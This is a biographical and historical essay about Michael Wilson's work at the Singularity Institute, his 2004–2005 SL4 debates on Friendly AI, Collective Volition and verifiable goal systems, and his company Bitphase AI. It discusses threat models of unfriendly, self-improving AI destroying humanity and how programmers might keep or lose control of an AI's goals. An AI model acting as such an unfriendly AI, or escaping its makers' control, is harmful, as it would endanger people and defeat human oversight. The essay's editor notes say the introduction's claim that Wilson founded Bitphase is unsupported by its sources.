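# Michael Wilson: from the SL4 mailing list and the Singularity Institute to Bitphase AI

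## The Singularity Institute and Wilson's time there

Michael Wilson is a British software engineer who in 2004 became one of the first people to hold a research title at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity that aimed to build a safe machine intelligence. Wilson also wrote at length on SL4, a mailing list popular with the institute's supporters, and founded a start-up, Bitphase AI, to work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, unlike narrow AI, which is built for one task. Wilson's career is of interest because Wilson took the dangers of AGI seriously when few people did, but still went into business to build it. The surviving record consists mostly of Wilson's own messages, with a few documents from the institute and its supporters, and leaves much unclear.

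### The list and the institute

SL4 is short for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on a scale devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and co-founder of the institute. The scale ranked how startling a picture of the future a person could contemplate calmly. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the list's first email went out on 6 February 2000, and its subjects were superintelligent AI, transhumanism (the use of technology to go beyond human limits) and existential risk. Moderators kept the discussion at that level. In a 2002 notice headed *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, the organisers called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said it preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics".

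In a single message of October 2004, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, Wilson (2004) replied in turn to at least eight correspondents, including Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, on consciousness, free will, evolution and the design of minds. When one of them raised the legal consequences of such technology, Wilson dismissed the question as "an SL3- topic", beneath the level of the list.

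Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins, who had met on an older transhumanist mailing list, founded the institute in Atlanta in July 2000, a few months after the SL4 list began. Timelines also counts Sabine Atkins as a founder. The institute's tax filings from 2000 to 2006 stated its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and when Wilson joined, it meant to write the software itself. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 and is now best known for theoretical work and for warnings about AI.

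### Seed AI, Friendly AI and Collective Volition

The software was to be a seed AI, meaning an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly. The institute described in a 2001 notice, carried by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation with many of the same supporters, a system designed for self-understanding and self-modification. The programmers write a first version that understands its own workings well enough to produce a better one. The better version is also better at redesign, so the next round can go further. The Singularity Institute's circle expected this process to become very fast at some point, and used "takeoff" for the stage at which a self-improving AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people.

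The institute's design drew on a theory that Yudkowsky (2002) presented in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He treated general intelligence as a large system of interdependent, specialised processes and described it on five levels, which were program code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. On this view, a programmer would have to get many different parts working together rather than look for one master algorithm.

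Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed so that its goals are, and stay, good for humanity. *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was the first book-length treatment of the idea. A seed AI's goals might not stay good, because a system that rewrites itself could also rewrite, or accidentally damage, whatever its programmers had put there to keep it safe. Yudkowsky also did not expect an intelligent machine to become kind on its own. He thought an AI would have no empathy, arrogance or rivalry unless its makers built them in. Wilson usually called the opposite of Friendly AI UFAI, or unfriendly AI, which covers both a machine that is hostile to people and one that destroys them in pursuit of a goal unrelated to them. The stock example on the list was the paperclip optimiser, an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips.

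In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a new way to set a Friendly AI's goals. Under Collective Volition, later renamed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Programmers would give the AI a procedure for working this out by studying people as they are, rather than a list of values. Wilson explained to the list that this meant "extrapolating you forward" to a more intelligent self, who then advises the earlier versions. He was appointed only weeks after the proposal.

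### The institute in May 2004

In a bulletin from the same month, *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, the newly appointed executive director, Emerson (2004), wrote that the institute aimed to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, in the form of a Friendly seed AI. Emerson described the theory of how such a mind would work as "close to completion", but the theory of how to make it Friendly still needed a great deal of work. The institute's policy was to start no project that carried a major existential risk until it had proof that the outcome would be good for humanity as a whole. There was therefore nothing to program yet, but Emerson called the search for developers a top priority.

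The Institute had very little money for its aim. The bulletin listed $8,600 in major and one-time gifts for March and April, $7,000 of it from one donor, and monthly pledges worth $280. A Michael Wilson appears among the one-time donors with $200. The name is common, though the timing would fit a supporter about to join. Emerson was also looking for large donors to match a planned $10,000 appeal, all of it for a "subsistence salary" that would let Yudkowsky continue working on the Friendliness theory.

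The institute also had little software. In 2001 it launched Flare, a programming language designed for seed AI, then dropped it after concluding that a new language did not help with the underlying theoretical problem. A working software engineer therefore brought something the institute lacked. Emerson was asking for people with expertise in both software engineering and cognitive science, and added that volunteers "who make the grade" might start immediately, part-time or full-time.

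### The appointment

According to Wikipedia's article on the institute, Wilson was announced as an Associate Researcher on 1 June 2004, the second official researcher after Yudkowsky. This comes from a copy of the article that a blogger made on 1 November 2005 and posted under the heading *Yudkowsky* (2005). The article has no reference for the appointment, and the institute's own announcement has not surfaced. Since anyone could edit Wikipedia, people close to the institute may well have helped write the article. They would be well informed about dates and titles but not fully independent in judging the appointment's importance.

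In the bulletin, two weeks before the supposed announcement, Emerson reported "two confirmed team members, including Eliezer Yudkowsky", but did not name the other. If the Wikipedia chronology is right, Wilson is the obvious candidate, because no other researcher joined at about that time. This is still an inference, since belonging to a future development team and holding a research title may not have been the same thing. Timelines lists the appointments of Emerson in March 2004 and Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director, in April, but has no entry for Wilson that summer.

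The Wikipedia copy also links the appointment to a recruiting document, *Becoming a Seed AI Programmer*, which it dates to the same day. But Emerson's bulletin of 18 May had already linked to a page of team requirements on the SL4 wiki, titled *So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer*. Either the institute released a revised version on 1 June, or the Wikipedia editors mistook a formal launch for the first appearance. In both cases, Wilson's arrival was part of a recruiting drive and seems to have been its first visible result.

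### What the post involved

The title "second official researcher" may overstate Wilson's job. The Wikipedia copy describes Emerson as the institute's second full-time employee and Anissimov's role as part-time, but uses neither description for Wilson. There is no record of whether the institute paid Wilson. It probably had no money for a second salary in June 2004, since it had to appeal for funds to cover its senior researcher's living expenses, and Emerson's invitation had gone out to volunteers. An appeal between July and October raised $35,000, which eased the institute's finances somewhat, but no document connects any of that money with Wilson.

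Distance probably shaped the work too. The institute was in Atlanta until February 2005, when it moved to Silicon Valley to be near its donors. Wilson seems to have stayed in Britain. In October 2004 Wilson hoped to attend a talk by Bostrom at ExtroBritannia, a British transhumanist gathering. In September 2005 Justin Corwin, who worked on AGI at a company called Adaptive AI and knew Wilson from the lists, mentioned in passing that Wilson was in the UK (Corwin, 2005, *Fwd: Introduction TRANSPLANTED from seedaiwannabees*). If Wilson did research with Yudkowsky, the two must have done most of it by email and chat, and none of that correspondence is public.

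Four months into the post, Wilson told the public SL4 mailing list that one feature of Yudkowsky's Collective Volition, the rule that programmers should leave the process alone as a black box, was "likely to be unworkable". Wilson thought the AI would need many trial runs with feedback from its programmers. The disagreement was technical and friendly, and it suggests that the institute's two researchers did not have to agree in public. Neither Yudkowsky nor anyone else at the institute has left a known account of how the two got on in private, or of whether such differences had anything to do with Wilson's departure.

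No known paper or program from the institute bears Wilson's name. That is weaker evidence of idleness than it would be at a university, because Yudkowsky was reluctant to release work that might help others build AGI, according to a commenter in a 2011 discussion thread, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?* An associate's notes could have been withheld for the same reason. But the same commenter credited the institute's research on Friendly AI to Yudkowsky and, to a lesser extent, Marcello Herreshoff, and did not mention Wilson. Six years on, at least one well-informed supporter did not see Wilson's time there as a contribution to the theory.

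Wilson's own words also suggest this. In October 2005 Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher on SL4, dismissed the list's work on Friendly AI as "armchair speculation" without a workable theory. Wilson (2005) replied in *Re: Loosemore's Proposal* that they had no such theory, "nor am I working on one". Wilson did claim to have done a fair amount of exploratory programming across several basic AI architectures, with each prototype small enough to finish in a couple of months. Wilson gave no dates for these experiments and did not present them as work for the institute, so they may well have been private projects from before, during or after the appointment.

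### When it ended

The end of Wilson's post is harder to date than the beginning. The Wikipedia copy of 1 November 2005 still lists him with Yudkowsky as one of the institute's researchers. Encyclopedia entries often lag behind staff changes, though this one was fairly current and included news from as late as August 2005.

Wilson's reply to Loosemore, written a week before the blogger made the copy, reads more like the work of an outsider. Wilson argued that formal theories of this kind grow out of years of work on a series of precursors, "which I /can/ observe the SIAI steadily making progress on". One might expect a current member of a two-person research staff to write "we", but the phrase could also come from an associate who had never worked on that side of the problem and was careful not to take credit for it. Together with the Wikipedia entry, the wording suggests that Wilson's connection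 to the institute had become loose by the autumn of 2005, whether or not the title had formally lapsed. No resignation, notice of departure or reason for leaving has come to light. Wilson was still defending the institute's research to its critics.

---

*Note to the editor: I left out the "Mini-FAQ" by the forum user Starglider, and with it the later dates and the disputes recalled there. No public page ties that pseudonym to Wilson, and printing the inference would unmask a pseudonymous writer, or credit Wilson with a stranger's words. Later sections should not rely on the link either. I also left out the statement that Wilson edited the Wikipedia article, because none of the pages support it.*

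## What Wilson argued on SL4 in 2004 and 2005

Wilson defended the institute's research without accepting all of its plans. In messages to SL4 between October 2004 and November 2005, Wilson agreed with Yudkowsky that most ways of building an AGI would end in disaster, but questioned Yudkowsky's ideas about how to build a safe one. These messages do not show how often Wilson posted overall, but Wilson sent two long replies to the same person about four hours apart in October 2005, and a month earlier had ended a twelve-point statement on AGI design with "I really must stop spending so much time writing emails".

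### Computing power and genetic algorithms

In the message of 1 October 2004, Wilson answered Randall Randall, a list member who hoped that advanced nanotechnology would arrive before AGI, apparently so that people could escape by spacecraft if an AI went wrong. Wilson pointed out that nanotechnology would also bring enormously powerful computers, which would make a dangerous AI easier to build.

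Wilson's argument depends on genetic algorithms (GAs), in which a computer makes many variants of a program or design, scores them, keeps the best and varies those again. Nobody has to understand why the result works. Wilson divided an AGI into a general problem-solving engine, which he considered moderately hard to write, and an "inductive bias", the built-in assumptions that let a system draw good conclusions from limited data. He thought a bias good enough for takeoff was extremely hard to write for the hardware of 2004, but would get easier as machines improved. Because genetic algorithms could "trade gigaflops for programmer time and understanding", he expected most builders to write the engine and a little of the bias, then let the computer evolve the rest. He warned that "hopeful fools messing about with GAs in their basement" could eventually wipe out the world.

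Yudkowsky (2004) had already given this warning in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, writing that growing computing power kept lowering the brilliance needed to destroy humanity and did nothing to help with Friendly AI. He also listed directed evolution among the dangerous methods. Wilson added an account of what the extra computing power would replace. But he didn't estimate how much computing power could substitute for a given amount of understanding, so his argument implies that the danger grows with computing power without predicting when it would arrive.

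Wilson also asserted that using genetic algorithms on an AGI would "hopelessly break" any system meant to keep it Friendly, but gave a fuller reason only in the twelve-point statement of 20 September 2005, a reply to Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who favoured learning about AI goals by experiment. Wilson argued that designers can verify that an AI's goals will stay within set bounds only if its components always obey their constraints. Evolved programs usually perform well but have no guaranteed minimum performance. Wilson compared the distinction to that between "soft real time" software, which normally meets its deadlines, and "hard real time" software, which must never miss one.

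Wilson recalled that this rule had at first seemed to exclude every powerful technique they knew, including improved genetic algorithms and neural networks that change their own structure. After some research, Wilson believed that all of them had acceptable or even superior replacements, but did not name any and offered this only as personal opinion. Without such replacements, the safe design might never run on a real computer.

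### Trial runs for Collective Volition

In the October 2004 message, Wilson complained that Collective Volition could not work as a black box, which was a little unfair to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky expected programmers to spend years tinkering with the procedure for extrapolating people's wishes before they relied on it. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he forbade adjusting the process once it was running. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. His reason was that programmers who steered would be taking over the world.

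Yudkowsky worried that people are poor judges of a better future. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, with its interracial marriages. Programmers who previewed humanity's future might likewise reject something good.

Wilson worried that when the process extrapolated a person into someone far more intelligent, it could lose something the person would have treasured without anyone noticing. The present person could not see the loss, and the extrapolated one would not report it. Wilson suggested that the AI running the process could act as a neutral party and question the extrapolated people to find such losses. But this made another problem worse, since their answers might change if they knew they were in a simulation.

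The disagreement is mainly about how much influence feedback gives the programmers. Yudkowsky thought they might fairly have three attempts, which he counted as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since picking one outcome out of three takes log₂ 3 bits of information. On the same measure, a choice among a thousand trial runs would give about ten bits. Wilson accepted that feedback would mean glimpsing possible futures, and proposed that Collective Volition itself should set how certain the AI had to be before it acted. That would take one decision away from the programmers, but they would still decide which runs had gone wrong.

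Yudkowsky's own account had a further difficulty. In June 2004 he told the list that the AI would treat its own decisions as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide, rather than consult humanity's volition as a body of data. A programmer who corrected the AI after a trial run would therefore be correcting its estimate of humanity's decision, and it is hard to see how the programmer could do that without bringing in their own preferences.

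Bill Hibbard, who had proposed basing an AI's values on human happiness, also objected to settling so much in advance. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) wanted continuing interaction between the AI and humanity, and doubted that everyone's extrapolated wishes would converge. Wilson wanted feedback earlier than Hibbard did, and from far fewer people.

Trial runs also seem at odds with Wilson's views on experimenting. When another member, Aleksei Riikonen, joked about building something roughly Friendly to "find out", Wilson called the desire to try it and see a "siren song, at least for us implementers", and condemned what Wilson saw as Goertzel's recklessness. Yet Wilson expected a superintelligent AI to run the extrapolation, so the programmers would need an AI they could trust before the first trial, and Wilson did not explain how they would get one.

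### One architect or a team

Wilson also wrote on seedaiwannabees, a separate mailing list, that the first AGI might well be the work of a "'one mad genius' architect". Corwin copied the passage to SL4 on 7 September 2005 to disagree with it.

Teams usually divide software into modules so that each programmer needs to know only how the other modules behave from the outside. Wilson thought that AGI "just doesn't modularise well" and was extremely difficult to explain, so one person had to hold the core of the design in their head. Wilson had tried designing an AGI with other people and reported that this did not work for anything nontrivial, at least while the field was so young. Wilson did not name them, so the remark may or may not refer to the institute. The lone designer would still depend on earlier research, and could have a team to follow instructions and design the supporting systems.

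Corwin called the idea of the lone inventor a theory without evidence. He wrote that Google looked like two graduate students' simple idea, but other people had designed the computer clusters, file system and MapReduce software that made it fast, and those systems shaped the company in ways its founders had not planned. Corwin agreed that AI needed more central planning than most software, and he did not want a huge organisation either. But he thought one person would be too prone to conceptual mistakes, and would sooner or later get stuck or run out of ideas.

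Stephen Reed (2005) supported Corwin the same day in *Development models*. Reed worked at Cycorp, a company of about fifty people trying to give computers common sense by writing it down in formal logic. He too had once hoped that a single motivated person could assemble an AGI from published research and open-source software. Six years at Cycorp had convinced him that the work needed too many specialists, from linguists and philosophers to experts in efficient logical inference, and that any one speciality "could entrap the sole inventor".

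None of this settles the matter. Different people could build Google's parts because those parts had clear boundaries, and Wilson denied that an AGI's parts would have them. Cycorp had a large team but had not produced an AGI. Corwin's worry about blind spots is harder to answer. If an AGI's design is too difficult to explain for colleagues to work on it, they cannot check it either, and Wilson believed that a mistake in an AGI could kill everyone.

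### Loosemore's hundred designs

Richard Loosemore doubted that any architect, alone or in a team, could work out an AGI's behaviour in advance. He had begun to explain why to Yudkowsky in September 2005, in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*. His reasons came from the study of complex systems, in which many simple parts interact and adapt. One of his examples was Conway's Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules but produce moving and repeating shapes. Loosemore believed that no equation would ever predict all those shapes from the rules. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, concluded that if working AGIs are complex in this sense, nobody can guarantee that one will be Friendly. He allowed that an AGI built on strict probabilistic reasoning might be an exception, but he thought this very unlikely.

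His remedy was to experiment. He wanted a development environment in which someone who was not an expert programmer could build 100 different cognitive systems, give them all the same data about an environment, and compare their behaviour and internal workings side by side. The systems would differ in their "local mechanisms", the rules their small parts follow. The whole process would take a week and be repeated with another 100 systems the next week.

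Loosemore hoped to study motivation in the same way. He had argued in August, in *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, that a motivational system underneath a seed AI's intelligence would determine what the AI felt compelled to do. Researchers could put different motivational systems into small AIs, let them meet in simple virtual worlds, and see which ones cooperated, how they responded to threats and whether they broke down.

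Wilson replied on 24 October that people had been building systems of this sort for at least two decades, citing John Holland's classifier systems, in which simple rules compete and evolve, and several projects modelled on the brain. Researchers had also tried thousands of approaches to connectionist AI, which uses artificial neural networks that learn their behaviour, over the same period. Loosemore had said that the development environment could build logic-based AIs just as easily. Wilson answered that anything so general would contribute nothing to intelligence itself and would be one more programming language for AI, like the institute's abandoned Flare.

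In a second reply that day, Wilson objected, more practically, that people cannot invent and enter designs that fast. A hundred designs in a forty-hour week leaves 24 minutes for each, while Wilson's own small prototypes had taken up to a couple of months. Designs produced at that speed would have to be either so simple that they sampled the possibilities too coarsely or so alike that they took far too long to cover them. The plan could work if someone had already built all the essential modules of a mind and only had to find the right connections, but then building the modules would be the hard part.

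This is a good objection to any claim that the method would be quick, but a weaker one to Loosemore's reason for proposing it. If he was right that small changes in local rules can transform the behaviour of the whole, a hundred near-copies might behave very differently, and researchers could learn a lot by comparing them.

Loosemore had challenged Wilson to name one case in which someone had systematically varied the local mechanisms of complete AGI systems. Wilson offered Eurisko, a self-modifying program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat tried hundreds of handwritten heuristics, or rules of thumb, and many structural features. He steered the program at a high level while it explored variations on its own. Eurisko shows that trial and error was an old practice in AI, but it does not meet the challenge because it was not a complete AGI. Wilson said in the same message that nobody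 had ever built one.

Wilson was harsher about Loosemore's proposed experiments on motivation. They did not seem unreasonable in themselves, but Wilson considered them "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic" and thought that designing a stable Friendly motivation by trial and error would probably kill everyone. Loosemore had proposed only small systems in virtual worlds, which seem unlikely to threaten humanity. Wilson's better point was that results from such systems might not carry over to a powerful AI.

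Wilson had also experimented with small prototypes, including a problem solver based on "enhanced genetic algorithms", which Wilson told Loosemore probably came closest to his approach. The program was far too simple to be an AGI, and may date from before Wilson accepted the stricter rules, but it means that Wilson knew from practice what they were giving up by keeping genetic algorithms out of AGI.

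Wilson was not working on a theory of Friendly AI, but defended the institute's efforts to Loosemore by comparing them to theoretical physics. The comparison is generous, because physics had successful predictions to show and Wilson named no comparable result from the institute. In the same message Wilson said that they were working towards a complete AGI. The twelve-point statement explains how both could be true. There Wilson divided the problem in three:

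- The content of Friendliness is what people want the AI to do. Wilson was "quite skeptical" of Yudkowsky's ideas about this.
- Its structure is whatever makes it possible to verify that the AI's goals will stay within bounds. Wilson supported Yudkowsky's work here and thought it very important.
- Tractability is whether a design with that structure can run on real computers. Wilson thought that the institute had done little on this, knew of nobody else who was trying, and had therefore taken it up, with a practical demonstration in progress.

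The statement also contains Wilson's best answer to Loosemore's complexity argument. The designers would only have to predict that the AI's targets would not drift out of a certain region, not what the AI would think or do. Wilson accepted all kinds of unpredictable behaviour within those limits. But by Wilson's own account, the theory so far made this look probable only for an AI with unlimited computing power, and Loosemore had asked for a working system, "not some fantasy with infinite computing power". Wilson's unfinished demonstration was meant to fill that gap. If nobody could fill it, Wilson thought that perhaps AGI development should go ahead with the best unguaranteed methods available, or people should enhance human intelligence first.

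### Five ways to give an AI its goals

On 15 November 2005 Wilson took up the content of Friendliness in a discussion with Russell Wallace, another member of the list. Wallace had proposed "domain protection", under which, it seems, an AI would guard separate domains where people could follow different paths. He now thought that his plan and Collective Volition might not be far apart. Wilson disagreed, and sorted the possible designs for a Friendly AI's goals into five groups:

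1. The programmers lay down permanent rules for the rest of history. Wilson put domain protection here, with every attempt to program in an "objective morality".
2. The programmers give the AI starting rules, along with higher-level goals that revise those rules as it thinks and deals with the world. The result may or may not settle down. Yudkowsky's 2001 design worked this way and so, as far as Wilson knew, did Goertzel's.
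3. The programmers give the AI starting rules and a fixed procedure by which people can change its goals. Wilson's example, which they called a failure scenario, was an AI that obeys any majority vote of the United Nations, including a vote to stop obeying the United Nations.
4. The programmers specify as little as possible and have the AI work out its goals from some other source, for instance by scanning the brains of everyone alive and extrapolating their wishes. It must finish this before it acts on the world. Collective Volition nearly fits, but keeps a couple of basic rules, such as trying not to create conscious beings during the extrapolation.
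5. The programmers give the AI one specific job, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, and have it shut down afterwards.

Wilson thought permanent rules were "just generally a bad idea", because people, let alone one person, could not think them through well enough to bind all of future history. Wilson did not quite rule out such rules, and had said earlier in the discussion that domain protection might form part of a workable hybrid. Wilson never ranked the five, but leaned towards Collective Volition, with more engineering of the process than Yudkowsky wanted.

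Wallace accepted that an AI would need to interpret people's wishes intelligently, or it might grant a wish that killed the person who made it, but he objected to the word "collective". He wanted an escape clause so that people who disliked the path others had chosen could take a different one. Yudkowsky feared that one precondition would lead to more. Wallace replied that even if a hundred preconditions would be bad, it was not necessarily right to have none.

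Yudkowsky had already explained why he would not start from individual wishes. He argued that a collective process could decide to give individuals their independence, but a system that began with independent individuals would have no way to redesign the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would last forever. Wilson agreed that in theory Collective Volition would supply an escape clause if one was a good idea, but he expected the outcome to depend on how the programmers set up the process "to a far greater extent than Eliezer might like". Wilson would adjust the structure and starting assumptions to make some conclusions easier to reach than others, rather than write in Wallace's clause.

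That is a compromise, and Yudkowsky already had an objection to it. He thought that anyone who tampered with the process to make it come out right might as well abandon it. Wilson could reply that the programmers must choose some starting assumptions anyway, and Yudkowsky conceded that their choices might have a huge effect. But other people would find it harder to notice and object to a bias hidden in the structure of the process than a written escape clause.

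Wilson then criticised Yudkowsky for being "obsessively concerned" with finding a single perfect solution. Wilson would rather see humanity reach the future "with a few problems to deal with" than have an unfriendly AI destroy the world while the theorists were still polishing their work. They admitted that this was outside their field and that the impression might be mistaken. It was partly mistaken, since Yudkowsky had written that the programmers must try their best to be perfect but "do not need to be perfect". Wilson still did not think anyone was ready to build a Friendly AI, and concluded that all current theory had a long way to go.

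## Bitphase AI and the decision to build

Bitphase AI was already a year old when Wilson told SL4 in November 2005 that nobody was ready to build a Friendly AI. *Company Overview for BITPHASE AI LIMITED (05272045)*, from the UK company register at Companies House, gives 28 October 2004 as the date of incorporation. The overview lists no founders or directors, so it does not confirm Wilson's part in the company.

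### A company alongside the institute

If Wilson was at Bitphase AI from the start, they did not leave the Singularity Institute to go into business, and probably had a place in both for some time. Bitphase began almost five months after the date Wikipedia gave for Wilson's appointment, and a copy of the article from about a year after the company began still listed them as a researcher. The institute could barely support Yudkowsky, so an associate would have needed another income, but that is only a plausible motive. Combining the two was not unusual in this circle, since Corwin worked for an AGI company and Goertzel ran one.

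Companies House classes Bitphase's business under "other information technology service activities", which could cover AGI research, consulting or ordinary software work. It lists the company as active, with accounts made up to 31 October 2025 and a confirmation statement, the yearly check of a company's registered details, dated 10 October 2026. A company can stay on the register while doing very little, so Bitphase's survival for 22 years is not evidence that it did AI research throughout.

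In a second reply to Loosemore, sent four days before the company's first anniversary, Wilson wrote that they had come as close to Loosemore's kind of experiment as anyone could "without embarking on a multi-year implementation project". The reply does not mention Bitphase. The remark suggests that Wilson had not yet begun a full-scale build, though it may apply only to experiments on an AI's goals.

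Wilson told Loosemore that past attempts at a complete AGI had taken years or decades, and that hardly anyone would admit to having tried and failed. People said instead that they had run out of time, money or staff, or that they would succeed with a few more years of work.

Wilson probably did not plan to hire many people. In the passage that Corwin copied to SL4, he favoured a single theorist and doubted "the real value of a large implementation team". This view would have suited a small firm and made it easier to believe that such a firm could succeed.

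### Reasons to build

The SL4 messages explain why Wilson thought somebody should try to build a safe AGI, but not the decision to do it through a company. The main reason was that only a working program could show that a verifiable design would run on a real computer. Wilson had taken up this question of tractability by September 2005.

Wilson saw a similar gap in theories of intelligence. Loosemore had complained that Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* did not solve the grounding problem, the question of how symbols in a program come to refer to things in the world. Wilson agreed that the problem remained open. Yudkowsky had proposed a solution in the abstract, "without much constructive detail". No one had yet tested most of the other credible proposals, and more argument on a mailing list would not settle which was right.

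Wilson also had a practical reason for this choice of design. They argued that an AGI open to formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, would resemble ordinary software more than a living thing. Computers are built to run ordinary software, so such an AGI would make better use of the hardware of the day than a simulation of something organic. Wilson thought this was "intuitively apparent" and gave no measurements. Loosemore took Wilson's approach for the old programme of building minds out of logic, but Wilson denied this.

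If Wilson was right about efficiency, a careful builder would not have to give up speed for safety. A year earlier, he had warned that faster computers would let careless builders replace understanding with brute force. Together, these claims are a reason to start soon, while computing power was scarce enough to favour people who understood what they were doing. This is an inference from messages written a year apart, and it depends heavily on the untested claim about efficiency.

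### Yudkowsky's case for waiting

Yudkowsky came to think that arguments of this kind were themselves dangerous. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that he looked back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have been fatal. He had also argued carefully for tolerating the risk of going ahead without full knowledge. He came to consider his estimate of that risk worthless, because someone who does not know the rules cannot work out the penalty for breaking them. He thought that only refusing to proceed until he knew it was safe would have saved him.

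AGI developers often answered that if they stopped to work on safety, a project that ignored it would win. Yudkowsky replied that he was not being "graded on a curve". The best project in the field could still kill everyone, and having the most safety-conscious staff would not help if their design was wrong. He suspected that founders could more easily imagine running out of venture capital, or reading that a rival had beaten them, than causing a catastrophe themselves.

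That description does not fit Wilson very well, since Wilson wrote repeatedly about mistakes that would kill everyone. Yudkowsky's policy is a more serious challenge because it forbids something Wilson had suggested in 2005. Wilson's suggestion was that if nobody could make a verifiable design run, perhaps developers should go ahead with the best unguaranteed methods they had.

Wilson's other fallback, enhancing human intelligence first, had once appealed to Yudkowsky too. A commenter on the essay quoted a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations pursue it if they had at least $100 million a year and a way around the legal obstacles. He did not expect anyone to provide the money, and meanwhile computers kept getting faster.

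Wilson wrote his messages three years before the essay, so he was not responding to it, but Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, raised an objection close to Wilson's concern with tractability. Legg commented that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so he thought a group that insisted on finishing the theory first was unlikely to win.

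Another commenter replied that arriving sooner was pointless unless the plan led somewhere good. The commenter thought developers might learn something useful by thinking about how to build an AGI, but should treat this as study for Friendly AI and not try to build one. This answers Legg's point about speed well but his point about design less well, because some mistakes show up only when people try to make a program work.

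A third commenter doubted that theory and construction could be separated, because a guarantee of Friendliness would have to cover the code and even the hardware. Otherwise an arithmetic overflow, in which a number grows too large for the computer to store correctly, might raise the value the AI placed on cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰. On this view, anyone who had fully solved Friendliness would also have built an AGI. That supports Wilson's decision to work on implementation, but it does not justify switching the result on before the proof is complete. Wilson did not make clear in his reply to Loosemore where they would have stopped.

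### Which kind of building

The dispute returned in 2009 over Eurisko, the self-modifying program that Wilson had cited to Loosemore. The post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) proposed that volunteers write an open-source version, since Lenat had never released the code and, as far as the poster knew, nobody had confirmed his results. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that a Friendly AI must modify itself precisely, so its makers need a precise theory of the intelligence doing the modifying, whereas Eurisko threw together whatever worked. He did not think Eurisko itself was far enough along to be dangerous, but he thought the same path would end in disaster "if it were followed far enough".

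Wilson largely shared this view of methods and had ruled out evolved components because they offered no guarantees. He differed from Yudkowsky over timing, since Yudkowsky wanted the theory first and Wilson was already trying to show that a design based on it could run.

One commenter compared rougher methods to designing aircraft by sticking on wings and feathers until something flew, but another pointed out that trial and error had produced aeroplanes before anyone had a full theory of flight. That history is a fair reply to the claim that such methods never work, but it is much less reassuring about safety. Early aviators could learn from crashes, whereas Wilson and Yudkowsky both thought that the first serious failure of an AGI might leave no chance to try again.

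In 2008 the institute joined Goertzel's company Novamente in providing seed money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, but the institute's own software was now a long way off. In notes of a conversation published by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute listed its main work as theory, publication and winning people over, and left a team to build a Friendly AI for the future. One of its central questions was still how a program could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same overall goal, a part of the problem that Wilson had called very important in 2005.

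### The technical bet in 2026

Neural networks have since overtaken the kind of design that Wilson favoured. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are built on them and now do much of the programming that once needed people. Wilson's belief that safer techniques could equal or surpass neural networks has so far been a poor guide to what would work first. The accompanying worry about guarantees has held up better, because researchers still cannot fully explain how a large network works inside, let alone prove that its goals would stay within bounds.

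---

*Note to the editor: I again left out the pseudonymous "Mini-FAQ", for the reason given in my first note. The start-up's grant, product and staffing, and several of the reasons for building in your brief, come only from there, so this section is shorter than planned. I also left out the Peter Voss comparison, because none of the pages support it. None of them names Wilson as Bitphase's founder either, although the introduction states it as fact. The register's list of officers may help to check this before publication.*
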